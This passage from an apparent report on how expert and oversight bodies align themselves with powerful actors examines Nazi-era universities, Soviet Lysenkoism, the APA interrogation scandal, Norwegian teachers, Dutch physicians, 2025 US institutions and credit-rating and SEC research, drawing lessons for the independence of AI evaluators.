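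Göttingen was more typical. It lost 45 professors under the law, including the physicist Max Born and the mathematicians Richard Courant and Emmy Noether. The University of Göttingen's *"Gleichschaltung" under the Nazi regime* calls the university's submission "practically unopposed" and names only three professors and some theology students as opponents of the regime's programme.

At Göttingen, too, the state introduced the leader principle, which gave the rector power to issue orders to colleagues. The first rector with this power, Friedrich Neumann, took office and joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. He suited the new rulers because the national conservative majority of professors also accepted him. Neumann used his new power with a zeal the state had not ordered. According to the university's account, he carried out the alignment "without recognizable doubts", as rector until 1938 and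 as deputy rector until 1943.

### The vow of allegiance

On 11 November 1933, the day before a national election and referendum, academics presented a vow of allegiance to Hitler and the Nazi state at a rally in Leipzig. A regional branch of the Nazi teachers' league had organised it, and the text appeared in German, English, Italian and Spanish. No law required anyone to sign. Reimann counts 700 signatures from about 2,000 professors, while other counts reach nearly 900.

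The share of professors who signed, about a third, is an unreliable measure of support for the regime. The signatures came from a limited set of institutions, including the universities of Göttingen, Hamburg and Marburg and many technical and teacher-training colleges. Many professors who did not sign may never have seen the document. Preference falsification also makes such a public statement hard to interpret, and not everyone who signed was a natural supporter of the regime. The Hamburg mathematician Emil Artin signed, lost his chair in 1937 because of his wife's Jewish descent, and emigrated.

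### Doctors, lawyers and physicists

The leaders of the medical profession acted earlier than most. In late March 1933 Alfons Stauder, who chaired the two main doctors' associations, agreed to put them under Gerhard Wagner, the head of the Nazi doctors' league. The associations also asked Jewish members of their boards and committees to step down. The civil service law came two weeks later and did not apply to the boards of private associations.

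Among lawyers, some associations had a choice and others did not. The government banned a small league of republican judges in March 1933. In May the Nazi lawyers' association, which had only 1,374 members at the end of 1932, stopped requiring party membership so that existing associations could merge into it. The national bar association joined voluntarily. The main judges' association joined as a group on 25 May and dissolved itself at the end of the year. By 1935 the Nazi association had about 70,000 members, including 16,348 judges.

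The German Physical Society was much slower to exclude its Jewish members. In September 1933 it elected Karl Mey, a physicist from industry, as president over the Nobel laureate Johannes Stark, an ardent Nazi who wanted the post. The Society did not ask its remaining Jewish members in Germany to leave until 9 December 1938, a month after the November pogrom, when its president, Peter Debye, wrote to them. Historians still argue about how much choice Debye had. Dieter Hoffmann and Mark Walker's collection on the Society places its physicists "between autonomy and accommodation".

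The Society survived those five years, so a private association did not have to do what the doctors' leaders did in March 1933. The comparison is imperfect because the regime needed doctors for its racial policy and may have paid less attention to physicists.

The journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* ("The Natural Sciences") also held out for a time. Arnold Berliner, who was Jewish, had founded it in 1913 with the publisher Springer and was still its editor in 1935. A law of October 1933 barred Jews from editing newspapers and political periodicals, but it did not cover science weeklies. Berliner lost the editorship anyway on 13 August 1935, and the British journal *Nature* publicly regretted it. Springer had kept him for more than two years under a hostile government, so it seems to have given in to mounting pressure rather than acted out of eagerness to please. Berliner killed himself in 1942,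 when he faced deportation.

### What party membership can tell us

About two-thirds of the academics who remained after the purge eventually joined the Nazi Party, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources. About 45% of doctors joined over the whole period, according to Michael Kater's *Doctors under Hitler* (1989). The lawyers' figures above are not comparable with these, because they count members of a professional association that had dropped its party requirement.

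Neither percentage measures how many people supported the regime in 1933. The party stopped admitting most new members in May of that year and reopened only in 1937. A professor who was not a member in 1935 may have refused to join or missed the deadline. Someone who joined in 1937 had seen four years of the dictatorship, but may have joined to improve their chances of promotion.

### Fear

If Peter Drucker's memoir is accurate, open threats made the faculty at Frankfurt comply. Drucker, later a famous writer on management, was a lecturer there, and Facing History & Ourselves reproduces his account of the first faculty meeting under a Nazi commissar. The commissar announced that the university would dismiss its Jewish staff, then pointed at one department chairman after another and said they would obey or go to a concentration camp. Everyone waited for a distinguished scientist, known as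 a great liberal, to reply. He asked whether there would be more money for research in physiology. A few professors walked out with their Jewish colleagues, but most kept away from them.

Drucker published this account more than four decades later, and its details are uncertain. He writes that the commissar set the dismissals for 15 March, three weeks before the law that authorised them. But the threat of violence at Frankfurt was real. Grüttner and Kinas report that in April 1933 students dragged the physiologist Gustav Embden out of his institute and paraded him through the city with a sign that read "I am a Jew".

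Professors who kept quiet after such a threat were yielding to it rather than self-coordinating. The liberal scientist's question is harder to classify because silence would have kept him out of a camp, yet he chose to ask for funding.

On 25 May 1933 Otto Meyerhof, a Nobel laureate in medicine, wrote to a colleague in England that the professors were ashamed of the expulsions but were being unusually cowardly. Meyerhof was of Jewish descent and had no reason to flatter his colleagues, so he probably had grounds to believe they were ashamed. If he was right, many of them were hiding what they thought.

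People who spoke up were punished. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Higher Education in Nazi Germany* reports that Eduard Kohlrausch lost his place in the administration of Berlin University after he opposed the student book burnings. It also describes how colleagues and students denounced one another.

### Careers

The dismissals created more than a thousand vacancies. Chemistry departments soon filled theirs, and the quick promotions won the regime the loyalty of many younger academics. According to the Holocaust Museum, people who voiced support, whether from enthusiasm or calculation, often received promotions or other rewards.

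Ambition explains loyalty after 1933 better than it explains the first declarations. The League represented established professors, who already had chairs, and it issued its March statement before the law had created any vacancies. Younger staff had more to gain, but they didn't run the League or the rectors' conference.

### Sympathy

Reimann thinks most professors who kept their posts were nationalists rather than convinced Nazis. On this view, they disliked the republic, saw Hitler as an ally and expected his movement to become less coarse. They would have had little need to anticipate the regime's wishes, because they already shared many of them.

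The best test comes from before 1933, when there was no dictatorship to fear. Heidelberg was probably the most liberal university in Germany. Emil Julius Gumbel, a statistician who lectured there, was a Jewish pacifist and socialist who had documented how leniently the courts treated right-wing political murderers. In 1924 he closed a peace rally by asking for silence in honour of the war dead, adding that he would not say they had fallen "on the field of dishonour". Nationalist students campaigned against him for years afterwards.

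*Die Nazis, der Fall Gumbel und die Heidelberger Universität* (Jansen, 2001) describes how nearly 2,000 people came to a protest rally after the state education ministry made Gumbel a professor in 1930. Three professors asked the university's senate to defend academic freedom. The senate replied that nobody should attack lecturers for their politics, but that this peculiar case gave it no reason to say so in public. The rector, Karl Meister, then made a private bargain under which Gumbel would stay away from Meister's inauguration and Meister would state publicly that experts respected Gumbel's work. The students objected even to this and refused to attend in their traditional dress and colours. Gumbel lost his position in 1932.

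The government at the time had supported Gumbel, so the university cannot have been trying to please it. Jansen attributes the university's conduct to thinly disguised sympathy with the students, and concludes that one can speak of self-coordination even at Heidelberg.

Shared politics does not fully explain why Gumbel's colleagues condemned him, however. Gatens (2001), in *Prelude to Gleichschaltung*, notes that the same professors defended Günther Dehn in 1931, a theologian who, like Gumbel, was a pacifist and a socialist. She attributes the difference to manners. Heidelberg prized tolerance, but only among people who argued politely, and Gumbel was sarcastic and combative. His colleagues gave him up to preserve harmony among themselves. Gatens argues that this habit had weakened the university's defence of academic freedom well before the Nazi state challenged it.

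Gumbel's case matters for any expert body because colleagues often find the member who uncovers and publishes awkward facts tiresome, and they can tell themselves that they object to the tone rather than the facts.

### Saving autonomy by giving way

Some rectors hoped that partial cooperation would protect the rest of their independence. In the spring of 1933, radical students were the most immediate danger on many campuses. *German Professoriate under Nazism* (Kelly, 1985) reports that at the rectors' conference of 12 April, the Prussian education minister, Bernhard Rust, outlined new laws intended partly to bring the students' revolutionary zeal under government control. A rector could reasonably have seen the ministry as a protector against the students.

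Officials in the ministries made similar calculations. On 7 March Franz Schlegelberger, a senior official in the justice ministry, told the cabinet that it could not execute the man accused of the parliament fire under a law passed after the crime. By 24 March he was presenting a draft law that allowed it. O'Byrne attributes much self-coordination to the wish to keep an organisation alive, and links this reversal to the Nazi bodies that were challenging the ministry's authority.

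When gangs of Nazis were throwing elected works councillors out of factories, the labour ministry defended its jurisdiction by doing the purging itself. One of its officials, Johannes Krohn, drafted a law that put state authorities in charge of the purge.

The bargain failed for the universities. From 1935 rectors answered directly to the Reich education ministry, and Reimann writes that the universities had fought one evil with a worse one. They might have lost their autonomy even if they had refused to cooperate, but by cooperating they helped to expel their colleagues.

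These explanations can all apply to the same person, and their importance changed over time. Sympathy probably mattered most in the declarations of February and March, because they came from senior professors who had not yet received specific demands. Fear and ambition became stronger once the state started dismissing people and filling their posts. The hope of saving autonomy better explains the behavior of rectors and senior officials, who had something to bargain with, than that of ordinary lecturers.

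### The view that the regime failed

Kelly judges the outcome very differently, calling the professoriate "a failure of totalitarian aspirations" in his subtitle. Some of his evidence comes from the party's own files. In a sample of 532 letters assessing academics, he found only 58 that strongly favoured the person on political grounds and 42 that were strongly opposed. The other 432, about four in five, took neither position strongly. Several thousand university teachers probably paid dues to the Nazi lecturers' league, but its leaders never seemed confident that many had joined out of conviction. At a 1937 conference, a ministry official even urged university rectors to show more "civil courage" against outside interference.

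Grüttner's book, as Hachtmann describes it, partly supports this. The leader principle was formally in force, but so many Nazi bodies competed for influence that weak rectors were common, and many universities moved back towards collective leadership. Reliable Nazis received the first vacant posts, but from about 1936 professional merit counted for more again. Of those appointed to chairs in 1937 and 1938, 53% were not party members.

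The Holocaust Museum nevertheless judges the remaking of the universities "broadly successful". Professors criticised particular policies but never organised resistance, and they contributed research to the war and helped carry out the Holocaust. The museum also warns that after 1945 many academics presented their earlier silence as resistance.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The regime did not turn most professors into ideological Nazis. Hachtmann argues that from about 1935 it mainly wanted science useful for war, and hiring a capable physicist who had never joined the party served that purpose well. He adds that professors started to turn away from the regime only in 1942 and 1943, when Germany was losing.

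An institution that oversees AI can be captured in the same way. If a testing institute's staff privately despise a minister but publish the findings the minister wants, their opinions are little help to anyone who relies on the reports.

### Does the comparison overreach?

Critics can fairly object that it is wrong to compare AI evaluators with people who lived under a murderous dictatorship. An evaluator that displeases a company may lose a contract, and one that displeases a government may lose its funding, but neither has to fear a concentration camp. The comparison can also insult people who make ordinary compromises today and trivialize what happened to the victims.

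The best reply is that some of the same conduct occurred without a dictatorship. Heidelberg abandoned Gumbel under a democratic government that had just promoted him. The officials O'Byrne studied adapted to parliamentary democracy in 1918 much as they adapted to Hitler in 1933. Both examples can be explained without terror, so self-coordination does not require fear for one's life. But they support only the narrow claim that expert bodies sometimes give way to protect their harmony or their position. They do not show how often this happens, or whether the small penalties that evaluators face would be enough to cause it.

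Most of the German evidence cannot support even that claim by itself. From the spring of 1933, people made every choice under the threat of violence and dismissal, so an act that nobody ordered might still have been a response to that threat. The purge also removed nearly a fifth of university teachers, including many of those most likely to object, which partly explains why the rest were unanimous. Many of the professors who remained agreed with much of what the regime was doing. If they would have written the same declarations without any pressure, their conduct is weak evidence of how an institution behaves when its members disagree with the powerful.

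Finally, one extreme case cannot show how often expert bodies align themselves. Historians study the German universities because they gave way so completely, and choosing cases for that reason would make surrender look normal. The 23 universities are also not 23 independent tests, because the same government pressured all of them in the same months. An estimate would require cases selected regardless of outcome, including bodies that refused.

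## Comparing other cases: bodies that aligned and bodies that refused

Studying only the bodies that gave way can show how they did it, but not which of their features mattered. Suppose a researcher studies ten institutes that gave way to a minister and finds that all ten depended on a single funder. If nine out of ten institutes that refused also had a single funder, then having one probably doesn't explain why the others gave way.

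*Games of Stalinist Democracy* (Kojevnikov 2000) describes how a selected case distorted the history of Soviet science. Critics of Stalinism made the 1948 ban on genetics the symbol of what ideology does to research. But the ban was one of five ideological successes that the Communist Party claimed in the sciences between 1947 and 1951, and the other four fit that picture much less well. In linguistics, for instance, the campaign silenced a revolutionary, anti-Western school in favour of the comparative method that linguists abroad also used.

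The cases below come from very different places, but they can be compared by what the powerful actor demanded, what the body gave beyond that, who refused, and what happened afterward.

### Soviet biology in 1948

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the existence of genes and promised quick gains in crop yields from "retraining" plants, which appealed to a government facing repeated famines. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019) report in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* that Stalin promised him the party's support in October 1947 and personally reviewed his speech for a session of the agricultural academy that opened on 31 July 1948. Some attendees still believed that the party would not decide scientific questions. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics or asked for the freedom to continue research. At the end, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and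 approved his report.

Three of the eight recanted immediately and four more later. In one recantation, reproduced by the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, the speaker said that a sleepless night had helped him think over his behaviour. Only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused to admit any "mistakes". The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years. No new evidence about heredity had appeared during the week, so the recantations were almost certainly a response to the party's announcement. The speakers had good reason to be afraid, since the state had shot 12 of the academy's 52 members between 1936 and 1938.

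Much of what followed was obedience. On 23 August the higher education minister ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. On 26 August the governing board of the Academy of Sciences, the country's main research body, issued a decree, *Michurinist Biology* (1948), that closed laboratories, removed the head of the biology division, and required biological journals to replace the geneticists on their editorial boards. In a second resolution that day, *On the Question of the Status and Problems of Biological Science* (1948), the board called how it had directed biology "unsatisfactory".

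Scientists showed more initiative in the wider campaign. In June 1947 the party had summoned philosophers to criticise a textbook by one of its senior officials. Stalin was known to dislike the book, but nobody told the philosophers why, so they had to guess. Nearly fifty of them gave critical speeches, and another twenty who didn't get a turn to speak insisted on adding theirs to the minutes. Dozens of similar meetings followed in other fields up to 1952, and Kojevnikov finds that academics organised most of them without any politicians. Many academics used the meetings to attack old rivals.

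According to a summary on the Austrian Academy of Sciences website, the historian Nikolai Krementsov's book *Stalinist Science* describes the system as a symbiosis of officials and scientists. Some scientists learned to exploit the controls as well as evade them. Krementsov writes that the scientific community "routinely exploited" official rhetoric in its dealings with the bureaucracy (quoted in Spinuzzi 2017). Geneticists did this too. One of them, Anton Zhebrak, lobbied for a new genetics institute with himself as director while writing to the Central Committee that Lysenko's monopoly was harming the country's reputation.

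The Academy of Sciences may have protected some of its staff by giving way. Its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, publicly endorsed Lysenko, whose accusations had helped send Vavilov's brother to prison, where he died. Vavilov wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". Borinskaya and colleagues say that his compromise let him handle the purge internally, and that the Academy therefore lost fewer staff than the universities did. But the minister's order of 23 August applied only to higher education, which could also explain some of the difference.

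The universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors, and several thousand people in all lost their posts or were moved from them. Scientists did not refuse together until 1955, two years after Stalin's death, when more than 300 signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko then lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, but genetics did not return to the curriculum until after 1964.

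### The American Psychological Association

The American Psychological Association (APA) was under no threat of violence when it wrote ethics guidelines for psychologists who helped with interrogations at Guantánamo Bay and other US detention centres. In 2014 the APA hired a law firm to investigate whether its officials had colluded with the government. The resulting *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) drew on more than 50,000 documents and interviews with 148 people. It concluded that officials had colluded with the Defense Department, mainly to "curry favor" with it.

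The Defense Department had no authority over the APA's ethics policy. Some of the department's psychologists wanted APA guidelines no stricter than the department's own, and an APA task force produced them at a three-day meeting in June 2005. About 70% of the 111 nominees for the task force came from outside the military and government, but the selection committee gave six of the nine voting seats to people from the Defense Department. An early draft would have barred psychologists from using techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a large loophole. A Defense Department member handwrote the replacement text, which contained no such ban. The board adopted the report within a week under an emergency procedure.

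Over the next three years, the association's ethics director regularly cleared its positions and public statements with a senior Army psychologist in advance. He also worked privately against resolutions from the Council of Representatives, the members' elected body, that would have barred psychologists from these interrogations.

The department was one of the largest employers of psychologists and paid for a great deal of their research. It was also about to decide whether psychologists or psychiatrists would lead interrogation work. Hoffman and colleagues found many emails about how to build the relationship and handle the press, but little discussion of which ethical position was right. An accusation of self-coordination needs this kind of evidence of cause. But officials on both sides worked together, so the case mixes self-coordination with capture in the stricter sense, which requires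 the beneficiary to act.

The investigators also cleared the association of critics' suspicion that it had changed its ethics code in 2002 to help the interrogators. The change let psychologists follow a law or an order that conflicted with the code, which critics called a "Nuremberg defense". Hoffman and colleagues found that the important changes predated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The investigators' conclusions are still in dispute. They could not compel testimony, and the events were about ten years old. Several of the people the investigators criticised sued for defamation, and on 15 May 2026 a panel of the District of Columbia's appeals court revived the suit and sent it back for the exchange of evidence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supported a request for the full court to rehear the case, says the panel focused on whether a March 2005 military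 document contradicted the report.

The three task force members from outside the department had asked for more specific limits and for definitions based on the Geneva Conventions, but did not get them. In August 2015, a month after the report, the council voted 156 to 1, with seven abstentions, to prohibit psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations (Rhodes 2015, *APA votes 156-1 to end psychologists' participation in interrogation*). Aalbers and Teo, in *The American Psychological Association and the torture complex*, argue that the bureaucracy had defied the will of the members. If they are right, a few officials aligned an association of more than 120,000 people without changing most members' minds.

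### The engineers and the Huawei sanctions

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes journals and technical standards, barred Huawei employees from peer review out of caution over US trade rules, then reversed the ban within days. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added the Chinese company and 68 affiliates to a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technical information. The rules did not mention peer review. IEEE issued guidance on 22 May, and its journal editors received an email instructing them to exclude Huawei's employees as reviewers. A screenshot of the email spread on Chinese social media, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*.

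Many members objected, and the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division (siliconindia, *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*). IEEE meanwhile asked the US government what the rules covered. The government replied that they did not apply to IEEE's publishing, and on 2 June IEEE let Huawei staff edit and review again. The revised IEEE guidance (2019) kept some limits, for example on technical discussion in closed mailing lists.

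IEEE's president, José Moura, explained in *A message from the IEEE President* (2019) that it had acted quickly to protect volunteers from legal risk. Violations can bring large fines or prison sentences. The explanation is self-serving but plausible, because an organisation that mainly wanted to please the government would have had little reason to ask whether it could do less. IEEE over-complied out of fear, and a single enquiry corrected this. If it had stayed silent, it would not have tested its exaggerated estimate of the danger.

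### Norwegian teachers

Norwegian teachers organised before they received the order that made them famous. In 1941 Josef Terboven, who ran occupied Norway for Germany, demanded a declaration of loyalty from them. Einar Høigård, a teacher in Oslo, wrote a reply refusing to give it. MacGregor is History's *Lararprotester 1942* (2026) says teachers across the country followed his example, left their official unions and formed illegal organisations.

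In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, who headed Norway's collaborationist government, ordered every teacher to join a new union and introduce pupils to Nazi doctrine. The teachers organized their reply through a secret network that sometimes hid messages in matchboxes, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *When 1100 teachers defied Hitler and won* (2023). About 12,000 of the 14,000 teachers sent the government letters refusing to join. According to the educational website AwesomeStories, they used identical wording and posted the letters together on 20 February. Time magazine reported that 98% refused, but 12,000 out of 14,000 is about 86%.

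In Granovetter's threshold model, somebody has to go first. The teachers addressed this problem by posting identical letters on one day. Each teacher could expect thousands of others to act at the same time, and the police could not single out an author.

The police arrested about 1,100 male teachers in March and sent roughly 500 of them to forced labour at Kirkenes, in the far north. Guards in the camps tried to make prisoners withdraw their protests, but only 32 did, according to the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group. The Barents Observer's *70 years anniversary for teachers' resistance* reports that the education department eventually had to declare the union non-political. *Articles about Sami school history*, from UiT, Norway's Arctic university, adds that the government never produced the new curricula it had talked about.

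The teachers may not have won through unity alone. *Release in Norway* (Gisborne Herald, August 1942) reported that most of the arrested teachers were back at work without having declared loyalty. The correspondent thought the German military, which feared an Allied invasion, had probably wanted to avoid unrest.

### Dutch physicians

The German occupiers of the Netherlands told doctors to join a new Chamber of Physicians. Membership would have required them to follow Nazi racial screening rules and barred them from treating Jews, according to the University of Northern Iowa's *Julius de Clercq Zubli*. Thousands signed a protest letter in December 1941. When the authorities threatened penalties in March 1943, about 6,200 doctors closed their practices.

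Time's *Medicine* reported that Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ran the occupied country, jailed hundreds of doctors, and that there was almost no medical service for weeks. It said the occupiers then gave in because they feared epidemics, and had the doctors sign a face-saving statement. This is a wartime report from an Allied magazine, so its account of what the occupiers feared is probably partly a guess.

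The doctors' refusal also had limits. Joods Monument's *Jewish physicians* records that in March 1941, nine months before the mass letter, the occupiers banned Jewish doctors from treating non-Jewish patients. The profession acted together when the authorities threatened the independence of all its members. It won that fight, but the deportation of Dutch Jews continued.

### American institutions under federal pressure

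In 2025 the Trump administration pressured universities, law firms and medical journals within a few months of each other. They all faced the same government and could use the same courts, so their responses are easier to compare than those of Soviet biologists and Norwegian teachers.

The US government cut university grants, saying it was ending discriminatory diversity programmes and protecting Jewish students from antisemitism. It revoked $400 million in grants to Columbia University, which agreed to most of its demands. In April, Silova (2025) noted in *The Academy and the Authoritarian* that the money was still frozen. Columbia settled in July for about $221 million and accepted an independent monitor, and the government restored most of the grants. Harvard refused a broader list of demands, lost more than $2 billion in grants and sued. In September 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled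 that the cuts violated the First Amendment and that the government had used antisemitism as a smokescreen. The government appealed.

Universities that had received no demand also changed their practices. Silova, a professor of education, describes administrators closing or renaming diversity offices and professors removing pronouns from their email signatures. She writes that she and faculty elsewhere had been warned not to use the term "DEI" in emails. She gives examples but no count. Some administrators may have been responding to real legal risk, or may have already disliked the programmes. She also names Wesleyan University as one that refused to abandon its diversity principles.

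That October the government offered nine universities a "compact" that promised preferential access to funds in return for limits on foreign students, a tuition freeze and other changes. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology declined first, and six others followed within three weeks. They included Brown and the University of Pennsylvania, which had each settled separately with the government in July, so a university's character can't fully explain its response. The compact set out its terms in one public document, and each university could see how the others answered. It also offered future favours, and turning those down is easier than losing existing grants.

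In his orders against law firms, the president accused them of partisan abuse of the legal system and of racial discrimination in hiring. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued, and between May and June 2025 four different trial judges struck down the orders against them. Nine others settled, promising free legal work worth about $940 million in total. Eight of the nine had not been targeted by an order, though some of those eight were under pressure from a federal inquiry into their hiring. The firms that settled mostly depended on corporate deals for clients that often need federal approval, while those that sued were better known for courtroom work.

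Medical journals gave up much less. In February 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, told its scientists to withdraw unpublished papers containing terms such as "gender", citing a presidential order on sex and gender. The editors of *The BMJ*, a British journal, publicly refused to make such changes. In April Ed Martin, then the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, wrote to several American journals suggesting that they were partisan and asking how they handled competing viewpoints. *The New England Journal of Medicine* defended its editorial independence in its reply. The journals faced much less pressure than Columbia did, because Martin asked questions without ordering any change and left the post in May.

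### What separates the two groups

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might help an expert body to refuse.

| Case | Joint position agreed early | Income outside the powerful actor's control | Courts that could help | Clear line to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biologists, 1948 | No | No | No | Weak; the geneticists asked for coexistence |
| APA, 2005 | No | Yes, including members' dues | Not needed, since there was no order | No; the guidelines were deliberately vague |
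| IEEE, 2019 | No; members objected afterwards | Yes | Yes | No, until the government clarified the rules |
| Norwegian teachers, 1942 | Yes | Little; most worked in public schools | No | Yes; no membership of the Nazi union |
| Dutch physicians, 1941–43 | Yes | Yes, from patients | No | Yes; no membership of the Nazi chamber |
| Columbia, 2025 | No | Yes, but large federal grants | Yes | No |
| Harvard, 2025 | No | Yes, but large federal grants | Yes | Yes; no government control of teaching and hiring |
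| Law firms that settled, 2025 | No | Yes, but from clients who needed the government | Yes | No |
| Law firms that sued, 2025 | No; wide support came later | Yes | Yes | Yes; the right to choose their clients |

There is good evidence that early collective action helps a body hold out when it has no courts to turn to. In both wartime professions that held out, members had prepared together, while the Soviet geneticists who spoke up one by one did not hold out. Italy in 1931 also fits this pattern. Silova reports that when the Fascist government required each professor to swear loyalty, there was no organised resistance and only 12 of more than 1,200 refused. But Harvard and the four law firms refused without a prior pact, so collective action isn't always necessary. It may partly substitute for legal protection.

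Every refusal in the table involved a clear line, and none of the surrenders did. This may not be because clear lines help bodies refuse, since a body may state its position clearly because it has already decided to fight, or keep it vague because it has already decided to settle. The wartime cases are more convincing evidence because the demand set the line. Teachers had to either join the union or refuse, whereas an ethics committee can weaken a guideline one word at a time.

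Having several sources of money is not enough to keep a body from aligning. The American Psychological Association had members' dues and still set out to please the Defense Department, and Columbia gave in despite an endowment of well over $10 billion. The Norwegian case does not suggest that independent income is essential, either. The law firms offer some support for the narrower claim that a body is more likely to settle if the government can hurt its main source of income. Whether a body could survive losing its largest funder matters more than how many funders it has.

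Going to court helped the institutions that tried it. Harvard and the four firms that sued all won in the trial courts. The firms that settled could have gone to the same judges, but a lawsuit takes months, and clients or researchers may leave before it ends. Courts also offer little help to a body that nobody has ordered to do anything, as the social media litigation showed.

With four conditions and so few cases, many other explanations fit equally well. The Norwegians and Dutch were resisting foreign occupiers whom most of their compatriots hated, while many German professors had sympathised with their new government. Historians are also more likely to remember refusals that succeeded, since a protest that the police quickly broke up may have left no record. Even the American comparison is imperfect, because the government chose its targets and did not make the same demands of each.

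The cases also differ in how much pressure a body can exert by refusing to work, which may matter more than any condition in the table. The occupiers of Norway and the Netherlands needed children in school and an epidemic-free population, so a strike by teachers or doctors caused them problems within weeks. AI evaluators have much less leverage. If every outside evaluator refused to work on a company's terms, the company could still release its model, unless a law or an important customer required their report.

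## Statistics and experiments on regulators and auditors

Auditors and rating agencies make thousands of similar judgements, so researchers can measure how judgements differ between people who depend on the party they judge and people who don't. A handful of historical cases is too few for this comparison. It is hard to know what an honest judgement would have been, because an overly generous rating looks the same as a deserved one when the agency publishes it.

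### Credit ratings under the client-pays model

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale whose top grade is AAA. Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings. Moody's then started charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same four years later, in July 1974. During those four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but Moody's was paid by the issuers and S&P by investors.

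Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap closed. A general improvement in the economy can't explain why the gap closed, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

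A more innocent explanation is that an agency under contract to an issuer should learn more private information from it, as Bonsall (2014) argues in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, so it doesn't easily explain why ratings moved in only one direction, and only for the bonds with the most at stake.

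Much more money was involved before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells the income in slices, and investors in the safest slice are paid first. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) used data on 916 CDOs from one of the three big agencies to compare the size of each AAA slice with what the agency's own model implied. The agency had made the slice larger than the model implied in 84% of cases. On average, it gave AAA ratings to an extra 12.1% of the deal.

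The pattern of the adjustments is suspicious. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA slice, it allowed 42.6% and the agency added another 26.8%. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest slice, the agency added almost nothing. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades, which suggests that the analysts were not correcting the model's mistakes. These figures can't show whether the analysts wanted to please clients or had become too confident during a boom.

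*Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) came closer to isolating the commercial motive by comparing how different agencies treated the same issuer. It covered 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency from 1999 to 2011, and controlled for the quality of the underlying loans as far as possible. Issuers got better ratings from agencies to which they gave more business. The study measured each rating by the extra interest that investors normally demand at that rating. When the amount of shared business was one standard deviation higher, this extra interest was lower by 41% of its average. The favours were larger for complex deals, where outsiders would have found them harder to notice, and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006.

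The causation could also run the other way, since issuers may take more business to an agency that is already generous. This would still be a problem, because issuers would be rewarding leniency even if no agency had changed its opinion to keep a client.

Individual analysts don't collect the fees their agency earns, but promotions can give them a reason to serve its commercial interest. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's tended to promote accurate analysts but was less likely to promote those who downgraded often. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. An analyst who noticed this pattern could become more lenient without any instruction from a manager, which would be self-coordination.

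The problem has continued since the crisis. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied companies whose loans become more expensive if their rating falls. Agencies were slower to downgrade these companies, and less likely to do so, when a downgrade would raise the companies' borrowing costs, especially if the companies were among the agency's most profitable clients. Settlements between the agencies and the US government did not stop this.

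### Staff who leave for industry

Much of the evidence contradicts the common assumption that regulators and raters go easy on an industry they hope to join. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested this assumption on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. A lawyer who wants a job at a defence firm could win its favour by being lenient, or could show their skill by winning hard cases. The data covered 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007.

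On the whole, the second explanation fit better. Treasury & Risk (2012), reporting on an early version, said that lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had been more aggressive in referring cases to the Justice Department and in naming chief executives as defendants. IR Magazine reported a 15.9% difference in damages. But the 2014 version also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defence firm employed more former SEC staff.

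The study covered only cases that reached court, so it would not count an inquiry that a lawyer persuaded a former colleague to drop. A watchdog group's investigator told The New York Times that his group had found current and former SEC employees in contact long before investigations reached that stage. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on whether these job moves weaken the SEC inconclusive.

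The evidence on credit analysts is similarly mixed. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2016) followed 245 Moody's analysts who rated securities between 2000 and 2009. According to ProMarket, 67 of them went on to work for one of the 20 largest investment banks. Those 67 had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time, but not on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* compared the ratings of analysts who later joined a company they had rated with other agencies' ratings of the same company. It found that these analysts inflated their future employer's rating before leaving, but found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of the other companies they covered.

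These findings are compatible. Banks want to hire good analysts, so analysts who hope for a bank job have a reason to be accurate in general, but they are most tempted to be lenient toward the particular bank that might hire them. Kempf's comparison also can't separate incentives from talent, because the people banks hired may have been better analysts all along.

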